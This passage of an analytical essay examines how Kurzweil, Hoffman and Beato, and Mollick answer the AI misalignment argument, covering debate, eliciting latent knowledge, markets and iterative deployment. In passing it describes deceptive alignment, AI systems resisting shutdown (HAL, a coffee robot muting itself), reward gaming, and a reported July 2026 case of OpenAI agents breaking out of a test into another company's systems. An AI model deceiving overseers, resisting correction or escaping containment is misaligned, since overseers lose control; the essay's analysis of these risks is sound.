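Kurzweil's example is well chosen, because a solution would avoid some of the difficulty he concedes. People who could not follow a superintelligent system's plan for a power grid could still ask whether the plan would leave them able to switch the system off, and a truthful "no" would be enough for them to reject it. They would still need to ask the right questions or rely on the system to judge what was relevant, and a truthful report of an unintended aim would not remove the aim.

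Debate is one proposed way to uncover models' knowledge. Two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to win. The French organisation CeSIA explains in its safety textbook that this gives each model a reason to expose its opponent's false or misleading claims, which should "in theory" bring out hidden knowledge. In the warehouse, the second model could point to five missing hours in the electricity record, which the inspector could check without understanding how the rest of the system works. The method is less promising when the decisive argument is too hard for the judge, as it might be in Kurzweil's game of Go.

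Some people who worry about misalignment also place some hope in research. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* says there is a large risk that AI systems will try to defeat humanity and succeed, but rejects the idea that people are doomed merely because nobody has yet worked out how to align such systems. Kurzweil's hope is reasonable for the same reason. However, he describes eliciting latent knowledge as a project that is "trying to develop techniques", so in 2024 it was a research problem and not yet a safeguard. He also expects human-level AI by 2029, which gave researchers about five years from the book's publication, and he thinks the arms race during that time could lead developers to neglect the work.

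### The Asilomar principles

In 2017 Kurzweil attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety guidelines for their field in 1975. The AI conference produced a list of principles, some of which he thinks have already influenced laboratories and governments. He sees close parallels to the principles in the voluntary commitments that leading technology companies made to the White House in July 2023 and in President Biden's executive order a few months later.

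Principle 7 is that if an AI system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why". This rule is sensible for systems that people can understand, but Kurzweil says people will not fully understand most decisions of a superintelligent one. The principle is a goal for researchers and includes no method for reaching it.

The principles against racing have a different weakness, which is that countries can ignore them. Principle 18 opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and principle 23 reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. A separate pledge commits its signatories not to develop weapons that choose and attack targets without direct human intervention. According to the Cato Institute, Kurzweil notes that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Israel have not signed it. He seems to sympathise with them, since he asks readers of the adaptation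 whether they would really want their own side to observe a ban that hostile forces ignored.

Kurzweil is more encouraged by official action, including the 2023 Bletchley declaration on safe AI by 28 countries and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. He expects early regulation to contain mistakes, and says the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn from them. That is a fair way to judge rules for products that people can recall, but it is less comforting if the mistake is to release a system that nobody can later stop.

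### What customers can see

Kurzweil also makes what he calls a "hopeful argument" based on the free market. He argues that buyers must accept each step towards superintelligence, and that people will build AGI to solve real human problems, so developers have strong incentives to make it beneficial.

This is a good argument about faults that customers notice. If a coding assistant deletes users' files, they will switch to a competitor, and the developer will fix the fault or lose money. Hoffman and Beato go further and treat wide public use as a safety method in itself.

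But customers can reward only what they can see. If two systems behave identically whenever buyers can observe them, but only one has the aims its developer intended, buyers will pay the same price, *p*, for either. If making that one safe costs an extra *a*, its developer earns *p* − *a* while the competitor earns *p*. As long as nobody can tell the systems apart, the market penalises the developer who did the safety work.

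A misaligned system might also hide the difference, which is the danger of deceptive alignment. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards catastrophe as likely, gives the extreme example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips and shows no sign of this until it is nearly certain to win. This example assumes the AI can plan that far ahead, but a system can satisfy customers better than it serves them without planning anything. The flattering system in the warehouse, for example, would probably get excellent reviews until someone used the vaccines.

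A reliable way to elicit latent knowledge would change this, because buyers, insurers and courts could then tell which system they were dealing with. So the market argument depends on the research succeeding first.

Kurzweil's market argument also assumes that a product reaches the market before it does anything dangerous. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes his claim in the book that "cutting humans out of the loop of AI development" will bring stunning progress. An AI system that designs its own successor inside a company has no outside customers to satisfy. An army that wants a superintelligent weapon is a customer, but its approval would not reassure many people.

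Joshua Huminski, reviewing the book for Diplomatic Courier, mocks Kurzweil for dismissing the harms of AI, including questionable conduct by large technology companies, which the market will supposedly punish. His better point is that society will not have time to adapt if change accelerates as Kurzweil predicts. Markets correct mistakes after people have suffered from them, and faster progress leaves less time between the first failure and the arrival of a more capable system.

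### Merger and the order of events

Kurzweil's most distinctive argument is that AI will reflect human values "because in an important sense it will *be* us", rather than a separate party with aims of its own. *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil*, a review of the book on the safety forum LessWrong, describes the outcome he predicts as a species of immortal cybernetic geniuses who live in symbiosis with AI and do not compete with it for control of civilisation.

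If people and AI systems became one, the misalignment argument would be much weaker. But the argument concerns the first systems capable enough to defeat human attempts to correct them, so it matters a great deal whether those systems arrive before or after the merger. The dates below come from the TIME adaptation, the book and its jacket, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account that quotes Kurzweil's forecasts.

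| When | What Kurzweil expects |
|---|---|
| By 2029 | AI can do everything that any human being can do |
| During the 2030s | AI becomes superintelligent, and brain–computer interfaces begin to add a nonbiological part to human thought |
| Late 2030s | Human thinking is largely nonbiological |
| Around 2045 | People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence at least a millionfold |

In Kurzweil's timeline, the merger comes after superhuman AI. Superintelligence and the first brain links both fall in the 2030s, but a sentence from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quoted by Publishers Weekly, settles their order. It says people will engineer the interfaces that vastly expand their brains "aided by superhuman AI". Superhuman systems must therefore exist, and do much of the design work, while people still have ordinary brains. If those systems were misaligned, they would be helping to design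 the implants. People could safely trust them with that job only if somebody had already solved the alignment problem by other means.

These dates put sixteen years between human-level AI and the full merger. Even if the partial links of the late 2030s count as merger, "it will be us" offers no protection for most of a decade.

Kurzweil's best argument about what happens after the merger would borrow from Hawkins. The new layers of virtual neurons would extend the neocortex, and a person's drives would still come from the same parts of the brain as before. Someone whose memory improves tenfold presumably still loves the same people. If the new layers learned only from their owner, it would be reasonable to call them part of that owner.

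But a company would probably train the added part, as companies train AI systems now. Kurzweil expects the merger to give people millions of times the computational power of their biology, so the brain would supply less than a millionth of the total. If the added part had learned unintended aims, its owner might be unable to tell those aims from his own.

Kurzweil sees the difficulty and asks where human decision-making will be once people's thoughts largely use nonbiological systems. He doesn't answer, and concludes that people should stop relying on an "unstable distinction" between humans and AI and work on making AI systems safe and aligned. This is sensible advice, but he treats the merger here as a reason why alignment matters, and later in the same piece as a reason to expect that AI will share human values.

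Kurzweil also makes a more modest version of the merger argument that involves no implants. He says that AI is growing out of a deeply integrated economy and that people already live in a "human-machine civilization". Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which presumably helps them understand what people value. But as Ngo and colleagues point out, a system can understand its makers' wishes without acting on them. The racing boat that caught fire in the lagoon was also a product of this civilisation, since people designed the game and chose the reward.

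### Nuclear war as a precedent

When Kurzweil was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable. It has not happened, and he takes this as evidence that humanity can also use superintelligent AI responsibly. He could add that active warheads have fallen from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440, according to the Cato Institute's review.

The precedent is relevant to his worry about an arms race. Rival governments avoided using weapons that each had strong reasons to build, and they later dismantled most of them, so a similar agreement on AI is not absurd.

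Nuclear restraint has no bearing on whether AI systems will acquire unintended aims. It required people to control themselves and one another, whereas the misalignment argument is about a technology that might itself act against them. Unlike a warhead, an AI system can learn, and it might behave well during testing in order to be deployed.

Even as evidence of human wisdom, the record of avoiding nuclear war that Kurzweil describes is weaker than it looks, because survival alone cannot show that the risk was low. Nobody knows the true risk, but if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year from 1945 to 2024, the probability of avoiding one for all 79 years would still have been 0.99 to the power of 79, or about 45 percent.

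Kurzweil hopes that AI will make nuclear command systems less likely to launch because of a faulty sensor, but the Cato Institute's review also complains that he does not address the danger that advanced AI could itself start a nuclear exchange. His opening question about how much discretion to give a defensive system comes close to addressing this danger, but he then drops the question.

### Spreading AI widely

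Kurzweil ends by calling for AI's powers to be "broadly distributed" so that everybody's values shape what it does. He also expects AI to improve defences against the dangers it creates.

Wide distribution of AI would make it harder for one government or company to dominate everyone else. This part of Kurzweil's case comes closest to answering The New Republic's charge that his book shows little suspicion of powerful states and companies. The effect on other kinds of misuse is less clear, since a tool that helps many people design vaccines might also help a few of them design a virus.

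How much distributing AI helps against misalignment depends on how much the systems differ. A million copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share the same unintended aims. Many systems with different origins could be safer because the aligned ones might catch the misaligned ones, but somebody must first know how to build an aligned one. Kraus suggests something similar when he proposes using cheap models to monitor more capable ones.

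Kurzweil's treatment of nanotechnology raises the same issue. He fears tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, and proposes a global "immune system" of protective machines to destroy them. The Cato Institute's reviewer observes that the protective machines have to be in place before the destructive ones start to spread. An AI defence against misaligned AI would also have to be in place first, and Kurzweil doesn't explain in the adaptation how developers racing one another would ensure that.

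### Hibbard's complaint, nineteen years later

Some of these objections are older than the 2024 book. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the earlier volume a good book that failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI. He found it puzzling that Kurzweil's section on dangers included scenarios for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but none for AI. That complaint doesn't apply to the 2024 book, where Kurzweil discusses AI in "Peril" alongside the other technologies and calls both forms of misalignment by their proper names.

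Kurzweil also seems to have changed his mind about technical solutions. In 2005 he wrote that "no purely technical strategy" would work against dangerous AI, because a greater intelligence would always find a way round the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard replied that this was untrue if designers could make the greater intelligence not want to get round them. Hibbard admitted that defences would be very difficult, and proposed that AI systems that complied with regulation should help detect and eliminate those that did not. By 2024 Kurzweil was recommending alignment research himself, which brought him closer to Hibbard on this point.

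The merger argument has hardly changed. In the earlier book Kurzweil wrote that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us", and Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" He answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful first, and everyone else later if the wealthy and powerful allowed it. Without regulation, he thought, the gaps in intelligence between people could grow wider than the gap between people and their pets, and the most intelligent might treat the rest accordingly. Kurzweil's call for wide distribution responds to this, but only as an aspiration. Hibbard's question is about which people's values AI would reflect, but according to the misalignment argument, it might reflect nobody's.

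Hibbard objected most strongly to Kurzweil's position on regulation. Kurzweil had argued in 2005 that an open free market was the best way to give AI human values, and had opposed secretive government programmes. Hibbard pointed out that nobody would want an open market in nuclear weapons, and that in the same month Kurzweil had co-written a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The objection has since become more awkward for Kurzweil, who still recommends markets and wide distribution for AI but now cites the avoidance of nuclear war as a reason for confidence, even though governments kept nuclear weapons off the market and tried to keep most countries from getting them.

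*The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil*, a LessWrong review of the 2024 book, recommends it and disputes nothing Kurzweil wrote, but criticizes his omissions, much as Hibbard does. According to the reviewer, Kurzweil acknowledges the risk from unaligned AI without addressing the arguments that it is grave, and does not mention Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's concerns. This is one reader's account, though it fits the adaptation, where Kurzweil accepts that misaligned AI is dangerous but never addresses the argument that it would resist being corrected.

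## Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato: an old fear, best met by wide use

Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato use less of the technical vocabulary than Kurzweil, who names both kinds of misalignment but does not explain why a misaligned system would resist correction. In the introduction to *Superagency*, they report the worry about unaligned AI fairly and place it in a long line of fears about technology. They recommend letting as many people as possible use AI, so that society can find and correct the technology's faults. Hoffman has co-founded two AI companies, led OpenAI's first for-profit investment round and served on its board, and he raises the conflict of interest himself.

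*Superagency* is about human agency, people's ability to make choices and influence their own lives. In a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), Hoffman explained that the title refers to the gain people get when everyone around them acquires the same new power. His example was the car, which lets its owner travel but also helps the owner when a doctor can drive over to see a sick child at home.

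A reader's notes on *Superagency* give the book's guiding question as whether people can "continue to maintain control of our lives". The misalignment argument is about control of the AI system itself. Workers could lose control of their lives to scheduling software that does exactly what their employer wants, but if people lose control of an AI system, even the employer can't stop it.

### From the printing press to the Terminator

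*What Could Possibly Go Right?*, the introduction to Hoffman and Beato's book, opens with the printing press, the power loom, the telephone, the camera and the car. All met scepticism, and sometimes violence, before people came to depend on them. Critics of printing predicted heresy and misinformation, and critics of the telephone feared it would replace visits and make friends too transparent to one another. Critics of the car claimed that single men were saving for a Model T instead of marrying, and that married men were divorcing to escape the pressure to spend.

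Hoffman and Beato then turn to automation, which labour experts in 1961 expected to keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", according to Time magazine. By the middle of the decade, congressional subcommittees were holding hearings on whether mainframe computers threatened privacy and free will. Hoffman and Beato point out that American unemployment is now lower than it was in 1961.

They turn to AI only after this. They report that some AI developers think superintelligent systems could cause human extinction, while other people worry more about malicious users, lost jobs or a small elite that keeps the benefits. They state the misalignment argument in one sentence, writing that many researchers expect AI to act very capably and autonomously "in ways that aren't aligned with human values or intentions". This is accurate, but it covers only the first step of the argument and part of the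 third. It doesn't explain why a system with odd aims would try to stay switched on.

The next paragraph is about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the Borg from *Star Trek*, and the Terminator. Hoffman and Beato say such stories have long shaped people's worst visions of the future, then ask, "But are they the right narratives?" They answer that the future is hard to foresee, for pessimists and optimists alike. The mass unemployment forecast in the 1960s never came, and neither did the flying cars of *The Jetsons*. They add that the future is even harder to stop, and from there on they write about what people should do.

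Hoffman and Beato present the claim about unaligned AI after half a dozen earlier alarms that came to little, and follow it immediately with three film and television villains. In this sequence they ask which story to tell about AI, not whether the researchers are right. They don't deny any step of the argument there. They don't claim that training reliably produces the intended aims, that a system with other aims would have no use for resources, or that people could always switch it off.

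Hoffman and Beato make a fair point about uncertainty, and they apply it to optimists as well. But if nobody can foresee the future, nobody can rule out the bad outcome.

### What the fiction has to do with it

The three villains are quite different. The Terminator is a robot that hunts people, but the misalignment argument doesn't require robots or hostility. The Borg absorb other species into a collective of part-machine minds, so they more closely resemble the merger that Kurzweil looks forward to.

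HAL is a less convenient example for Hoffman and Beato. In the film, HAL kills members of its crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, and it tells the survivor that he would jeopardise the mission. Byrnes's coffee robot does roughly the same thing when it switches off its microphone so that nobody can change its order. The resemblance to a 1960s screenplay is not evidence for or against real systems behaving this way.

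Hoffman and Beato may well be right that films make the danger easy for many people to imagine, but that would not show whether the fear is justified. The boat that circled in the lagoon and the program that ran past its coin came from experiments, and anyone who wants to dispute the results can look at how the researchers trained the systems.

Newspapers have since begun to separate the fiction from the argument. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the current dispute was mainly about misuse and loss of control and had little to do with scenes from *Terminator*.

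### What the old alarms show

The earlier fears were about what people would do with a tool, or what the tool would do to their habits. Nobody in the fifteenth century worried that a printing press would choose its own books and resist being stopped. The history of printing therefore provides very little evidence about whether an AI system might acquire unintended aims, and none about whether it would protect them. Hoffman and Beato acknowledge this objection, reporting that worried observers insist "the technology itself is different this time", but they don't explain why the observers are wrong.

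Their list is also selective, because they chose technologies that became "mainstays of modern living". A technology that people restricted or gave up because the alarm was justified wouldn't be on it. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful design in technology, made a similar point on Hoffman's podcast, in an episode the centre republished as *FEED DROP*. Raskin said the most outdated belief in AI was that people will muddle through because they always have. He gave humanity a C minus for its handling of the industrial revolution, citing child labour, lead poisoning and industrial chemicals in rainwater, and thought the same performance with AI would become an F. Hoffman agreed that people need a better grade and said AI could help them get one.

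Some of the alarmists on the list were partly right. The critics of printing expected heresy and a weaker clergy, and Europe got both. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that nearly a century of religious war followed the arrival of the press, and he sensibly concluded that societies should manage such transitions better. But he and Beato call the same critics "doom-mongers" in their book's introduction. The long-run benefits of printing were enormous, and people could enjoy them because religious wars, however terrible, leave survivors.

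The history does give readers a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. The labour experts of 1961 were serious people who saw the numbers of bakers, meatcutters and car workers falling and extended the trend. They presumably missed the work that did not yet exist. Safety writers also reason from a few observations to systems that nobody has built, and they may be missing something just as large, such as a training method that makes the problem easy. But the history can't show that the risk is close to zero, because the earlier experts were wrong about a different kind of question.

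Many of the people now raising the alarm are also building the technology. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint. By contrast, most fifteenth-century critics of printing were not printers. AI builders may exaggerate the power of what they sell, but they know more about it than the clergy knew about movable type.

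### The four camps

Hoffman and Beato sort the people who argue about AI into four camps. These are the descriptions that Hoffman gave the Council and that Knowledge at Wharton published when he visited the business school:

- Doomers think AI threatens human existence and want to stop it.
- Gloomers think AI is coming whatever anyone does, and expect it to destroy jobs and push people aside.
- Zoomers think the technology is wonderful and want as much of it as possible, as fast as possible.
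- Bloomers also want to move quickly, but with an eye on the risks. Hoffman counts himself among them.

Hoffman told the Council that "doomer" is not an insult because doomers chose the name. That is true of some of them. Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* introduces the podcaster Liron Shapira as a man who considers himself a doomer. The host says Shapira worries that AI could threaten the human species if it reaches superintelligence. Hoffman summarized the doomers' view as "The robots are coming for us," but the host does not mention robots when describing Shapira's worry.

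Hoffman's definition also combines a belief that AI is dangerous with support for stopping it, and many people hold the belief without wanting to stop AI. Shah and colleagues, who plan for severe misalignment, work at Google DeepMind, which builds AI. Raskin told Hoffman that the present race to build AI sounded to him like an existential threat. When Hoffman's co-host, Aria Finger, concluded that Raskin must favour a pause, Raskin objected that this left out too much of his view. He still wanted the benefits, and wanted companies to coordinate so that they could develop AI differently.

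Many people Hoffman would call gloomers would reject the fatalism he attributes to them. At the Council, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy presented Hoffman with the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that innovation tends to concentrate wealth and power unless political institutions protect the public. Someone who believes this may be gloomy about AI under today's institutions, but the argument is a reason to change them.

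Zoomers would probably accept their description, and might ask how bloomers differ. Hoffman wants a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than an average general practitioner and costing less than $5 an hour to run. He said the suffering before it arrives is "all on us" for not building it sooner, which a zoomer could also say. But unlike zoomers, Hoffman wants companies to have safety plans and submit to audits, and he is cautious about publishing powerful models for anyone to download.

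Of Hoffman's four categories, only the bloomer is described as sensible about risk, a quality almost everyone in the debate would claim. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for AI companies to slow the development of their most powerful models. Both worry too much about losing control of AI to be bloomers, but they still want its benefits and are too eager to build it to be doomers.

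The camps sort people by mood and by the speed they prefer, so a reader of *Superagency* can choose to be a bloomer without deciding whether any step of the misalignment argument is false. Shapira's "Doom Train" sorts people by the claim they reject, with each claim a stop where they can get off. His scheme is more useful for judging an optimist book because people who reject the argument have to identify the claim they think is false.

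### Why Hoffman thinks a pause would fail

Hoffman and Beato's most persuasive argument is that banning anything is difficult. People form groups and compete, they write, and each group is good at presenting its own interest as the general good. A group finds it hard to hold back a technology among its own members, and a nation finds it harder. Worldwide agreement would be harder still, because the parties are armed and have different religions. They add that the problem gets harder as the technology becomes more powerful.

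In his conversation with Raskin, Hoffman used this to explain why he thinks letters calling for a pause are "frankly dumb". He argued that only companies that care about humanity's interests will heed such letters. If those companies slow down and the others don't, the companies that care least will design the most advanced systems.

Hoffman's objection is strong against a long voluntary pause but fairly weak against a short one by companies with a clear lead. Suppose the careful companies are twelve months ahead of a careless one that continues at its usual pace. If they stop for six months, they still lead by six months at the end, and the world has gained half a year. If they stop for eighteen months, the careless company catches up after twelve and leads for the last six.

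A compulsory ban would avoid the problem of relying on volunteers but create another. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that when the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". This is a serious drawback. A ban would need less surveillance as long as training an advanced model requires a vast data centre, which inspectors can find, and more if training becomes cheap enough to hide.

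None of this makes AI less dangerous. If the most powerful technologies are the hardest to restrain, people will find it especially hard to avoid building a dangerously misaligned AI. Hoffman and Beato give a good reason to doubt that restraint will work, but a safety writer could accept their whole argument and become more worried.

Hoffman accepts partial restraint elsewhere. He told the Council that American export controls on chips slow China down without stopping it, and that autonomous weapons will need something like the Geneva conventions. Slowing a technology can be worthwhile if researchers use the time. Hoffman and Beato write that "if a technology can be created, humans will create it", which leaves open when and by whom. Wang, by contrast, urged the industry to reconsider whether superintelligence is inevitable.

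Hoffman and Beato advise steering towards a better future that makes worse ones harder to reach. This could mean developing vaccines faster to counter a man-made disease, and would presumably mean using other, trustworthy AI systems to counter a misaligned one. The latter approach has the same difficulty as Kurzweil's AI defences.

### Cars, seatbelts and iterative deployment

Their preferred remedy is iterative deployment, a term they take from OpenAI for releasing systems in steps and correcting them based on how people use them. They want billions of people to have hands-on access to AI and to experiment with it as they choose.

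Hoffman argues in part that nobody can plan the future in detail. At the Council, he used cars as an example. Manufacturers put them on the road, people saw what happened, and regulators eventually required seatbelts over the industry's objections. He thinks this works better than trying to imagine "all million things that could possibly go wrong". He said that regulators who write detailed prohibitions in advance expect too much of anyone's intelligence, including his own.

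Wide use also exposes faults that laboratory testing would miss. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Fifty testers who hold 100 conversations each have about a 5 percent chance of seeing the fault even once. A million users who hold one conversation each will encounter it about ten times. No company can employ a million testers, and real users also ask questions that testers wouldn't think of.

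Hoffman also thinks innovation and safety can support each other. He suggested to the Council that governments should measure a harm and charge companies for it, but let them work out how to prevent it. A social network might pay little if one person saw a terrorist video, more if 10,000 did, and still more if 100,000 did. Its engineers would then have a reason to find inventive ways to prevent the harm. A safer product also earns trust, which lets a company release the next one sooner.

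The case is strong for faults of this kind. The harms in Hoffman's examples all add up person by person. He told Raskin that a vaccine given to a million people might harm five of them and save 5,000. He also said companies could easily keep children off adult services if they accepted about 98 percent accuracy. That is reasonable for age checks, because one teenager who gets through does limited damage. But if 100 separate AI systems each had a 98 percent chance of staying under control, the chance that all of them would is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent. That matters if one escaped system could do irreparable harm, and the misalignment argument is about systems that could.

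People learned from car crashes because they could see them, most of the population survived them, and the manufacturer could change the next model. A deceptively aligned system would behave well until it had a chance of success, so a million ordinary conversations would reveal no more than 5,000 would. Developers also could not recall and fix a system that had escaped their control. There is now some evidence on whether weaker systems give enough warning before that point.

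Hoffman recognises the problem of irreversibility in one case. He supports open-source software, but he is wary of companies publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone can then run and alter the model. Someone could adapt such a model to give advice on making and delivering anthrax. He told the Council, "let's not have that running around, please." A developer can correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of strangers have copied. Iterative deployment therefore depends on the developer keeping control of the system, which it would also lose if a misaligned AI copied itself elsewhere.

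Companies also learn from wide use only what they choose to measure. Raskin argued that only AI companies can know how many suicides their chatbots have prevented or caused, and that they have a reason not to look, because finding out would create legal liability. Hoffman said he agreed "1000%" and that companies should have to give audited answers to a set list of questions.

Users may also reward the wrong behavior. Raskin described a paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, in which AI systems told to be ethical and not to lie competed for likes, sales and engagement. He said from memory that an 8 percent gain in engagement came with a 188 percent rise in disinformation. If the figures are even roughly right, a system's popularity with users is a poor measure of whether it follows its developers' instructions.

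OpenAI itself has begun to look beyond deployment. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports Altman's view that the industry's earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with the release of finished models. He now wants tools that cover development too, and says OpenAI prepares an explicit safety case before some of the training runs it expects to make a model much more capable. This wider scope fits a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No customer could have reported that fault, because it appeared during internal testing.

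### What Hoffman says about extinction

Hoffman has taken the danger more seriously over time. In December 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’* (Sternlicht, 2023) described him as believing that AI's risks were merely speed bumps. When *Superagency* came out in January 2025, EconTalk's description of his interview with the economist Russ Roberts, *Why AI Is Good for Humans (with Reid Hoffman)* (2025), called him "unafraid and even optimistic" about the human future.

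That same week, the moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Hoffman to argue the doomers' case as if he were back in a school debating club. He said that machines would become much smarter than people, and that either hostile people would then direct them or the machines would wonder why they needed "semi-stupid monkeys" who were in their way. He added that he takes part in many "science fiction conversations" about superintelligence, and that it isn't at all clear anyone will build it.

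The remark about people being in the way comes close to instrumental convergence. But the machines Hoffman describes are contemptuous, and he doesn't explain where their aims come from or why their makers couldn't correct them. Hawkins answers this version of the argument when he denies that intelligence brings human drives with it.

Hoffman could not easily use Hawkins's answer himself. When the moderator asked him to define AGI, he described an agent that can set its own goals across a broad range of tasks and achieve them. He may have meant only the smaller goals that serve a person's request, such as finding a lubricant for the gear in Byrnes's Mars colony. But the system could still choose bad smaller goals, and Hoffman gives no reason to think it wouldn't.

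Hoffman's doubt about superintelligence is a real objection to the popular version of the argument. It is a weaker objection to the version by Ngo and colleagues, which starts from systems that perform at roughly human level. Hoffman himself expects people to routinely work with several AI agents each.

Raskin drew a fuller answer from Hoffman, who said that in an ordinary debate he would put the chance of the danger Raskin described at zero, but that he actually thought it was higher, which he found "stunning". He expressed great respect for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton but rejected a 60 percent chance of human extinction, saying that only an asteroid on a direct collision course would deserve such a figure. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams, and even a 10 percent chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth would get a great deal of attention.

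Hoffman also called the hope of complete control over AI "a chimera". He noted that computer scientists have long tried to prove mathematically that programs do what their designers specified, and have never got this to work effectively even for ordinary software. He is probably right that no one will achieve complete control. He still supports improving control, and said that it doesn't matter right now but may in three years. On that timetable, researchers would have to do much of the work before wide use had shown them that they needed it.

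Hoffman asked critics to accept that the race will continue and to propose measures that would change the odds. The request is reasonable, and many safety writers propose such measures. Hoffman himself praised President Biden's executive order for requiring companies to test their models for dangerous behaviour and keep a security plan. These measures would also help against misalignment, if the tests can detect it.

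By September 2026 Hoffman had dropped the language of speed bumps. In *AI for All Americans*, a post on his own site, Hoffman (2026) wrote, "There is genuine existential risk", and called it "genuinely complicated". He described experts as wrestling with it in good faith and mentioned independent safety evaluations, government oversight and international cooperation. He also wrote that the people building AI can't warn the public that they may lose their jobs or their lives to it and then ask them to welcome it "on faith". In the introduction to *Superagency*, he and Beato had presented much the same warnings as the latest in a series that began with the printing press.

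Hoffman's practical advice has changed less. At about the same time, he gave the Washington Post an interview, which the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ summarised in *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026). Both supporters and opponents of rapid development worried him, and he wanted government and industry to show people practical benefits, such as free AI assistants for health, education and legal questions. In response to calls to slow down, he acknowledged the threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons but said that AI can also strengthen cyber defences and speed up vaccines. This reply addresses misuse, not misalignment. A vaccine would protect people from an engineered virus even if a misaligned AI had released it, but it would not stop the AI.

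## Books that set the argument aside

Hoffman and Beato mention the misalignment argument in one sentence of a long history of alarms. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, introduces it more fully and then explains why he would rather write about something else. Four other optimist books barely discuss it. Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan write only about a period in which they expect no machine to match human intelligence. Salman Khan writes about schools, Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler worry more about human minds than artificial ones, and Nick Bostrom assumes the problem has been solved.

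Setting the argument aside does not refute it. Authors may choose their subjects, but it matters whether they tell readers what they have left out, and whether their promises could still come true if the argument were right.

### Aligning the alien

In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2024) presents himself as a student of how people use technology and says more than once that he is not a computer scientist. His team had spent months building each of its computer simulations for teaching business skills such as negotiation. Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he gave it a paragraph of instructions, and it ran a negotiation exercise that he estimated did 80 percent of what one of those simulations did. Most of the book is a guide to using systems like ChatGPT at work and in class.

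"No one really knows where this is all heading, including me," he writes, and he adds that it isn't entirely clear why the systems can do what they do, even though people built them. The misalignment argument starts from much the same observation.

The second of the book's nine chapters, "Aligning the Alien", is 19 pages long. According to Lim (2024), in *Book Review. Mollick, Ethan (2024). Co-intelligence*, it begins with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI system that becomes superintelligent and goes on making paperclips in ways that harm humanity. Wally Boston's chapter-by-chapter review adds that a machine cleverer than its makers could design still cleverer machines, and do so faster than people could. The result might cure diseases if it shared human aims, or choose to wipe people out if it did not. Mollick also reports that in 2023 the heads of major AI companies acknowledged a risk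 of human extinction.

This is a fair summary for a business book, and neither reviewer mentions an attempt to refute the argument. Mollick moves on to problems that AI has already caused. Developers take text from the internet without asking the people who wrote it. Some image models draw well-paid professionals as mostly white and male. Users trick chatbots into breaking their rules, and outsiders can modify open-source models for harmful purposes. A developer could fix all of these problems and still have a system with unintended aims.

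One item on his list, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does bear on misalignment. Developers use it to try to correct a model's bad behaviour by rewarding the answers that people prefer. According to Lim, the chapter treats this method as helpful but not foolproof. One reason is that people can reward behaviour that only looks right, as they did with the robotic claw that appeared to grasp its ball.

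Mollick's other examples, according to Wink's *Living and working with AI*, include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which quickly turned vile in public in 2016, and the journalist Kevin Roose's 2023 encounter with the company's Bing chatbot. In both cases, Microsoft released a system that behaved in ways the company hadn't intended. Mollick could have used these cases to connect the paperclip machine to products his readers knew.

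### Who said 12 percent and who said 2

According to Boston, Mollick also reports that some AI experts see a 12 percent chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while "other AI experts" put the chance closer to 2 percent. Rose (2024) gives only the 12 percent figure in *Learning to Live With AI*, a review for the Wall Street Journal.

Both numbers come from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together experts on particular dangers (such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases) with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The median AI expert gave the 12 percent, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. Boston misdescribes the second group, which makes it look as if AI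 experts disagree among themselves by a factor of six, when the gap was between AI experts and superforecasters.

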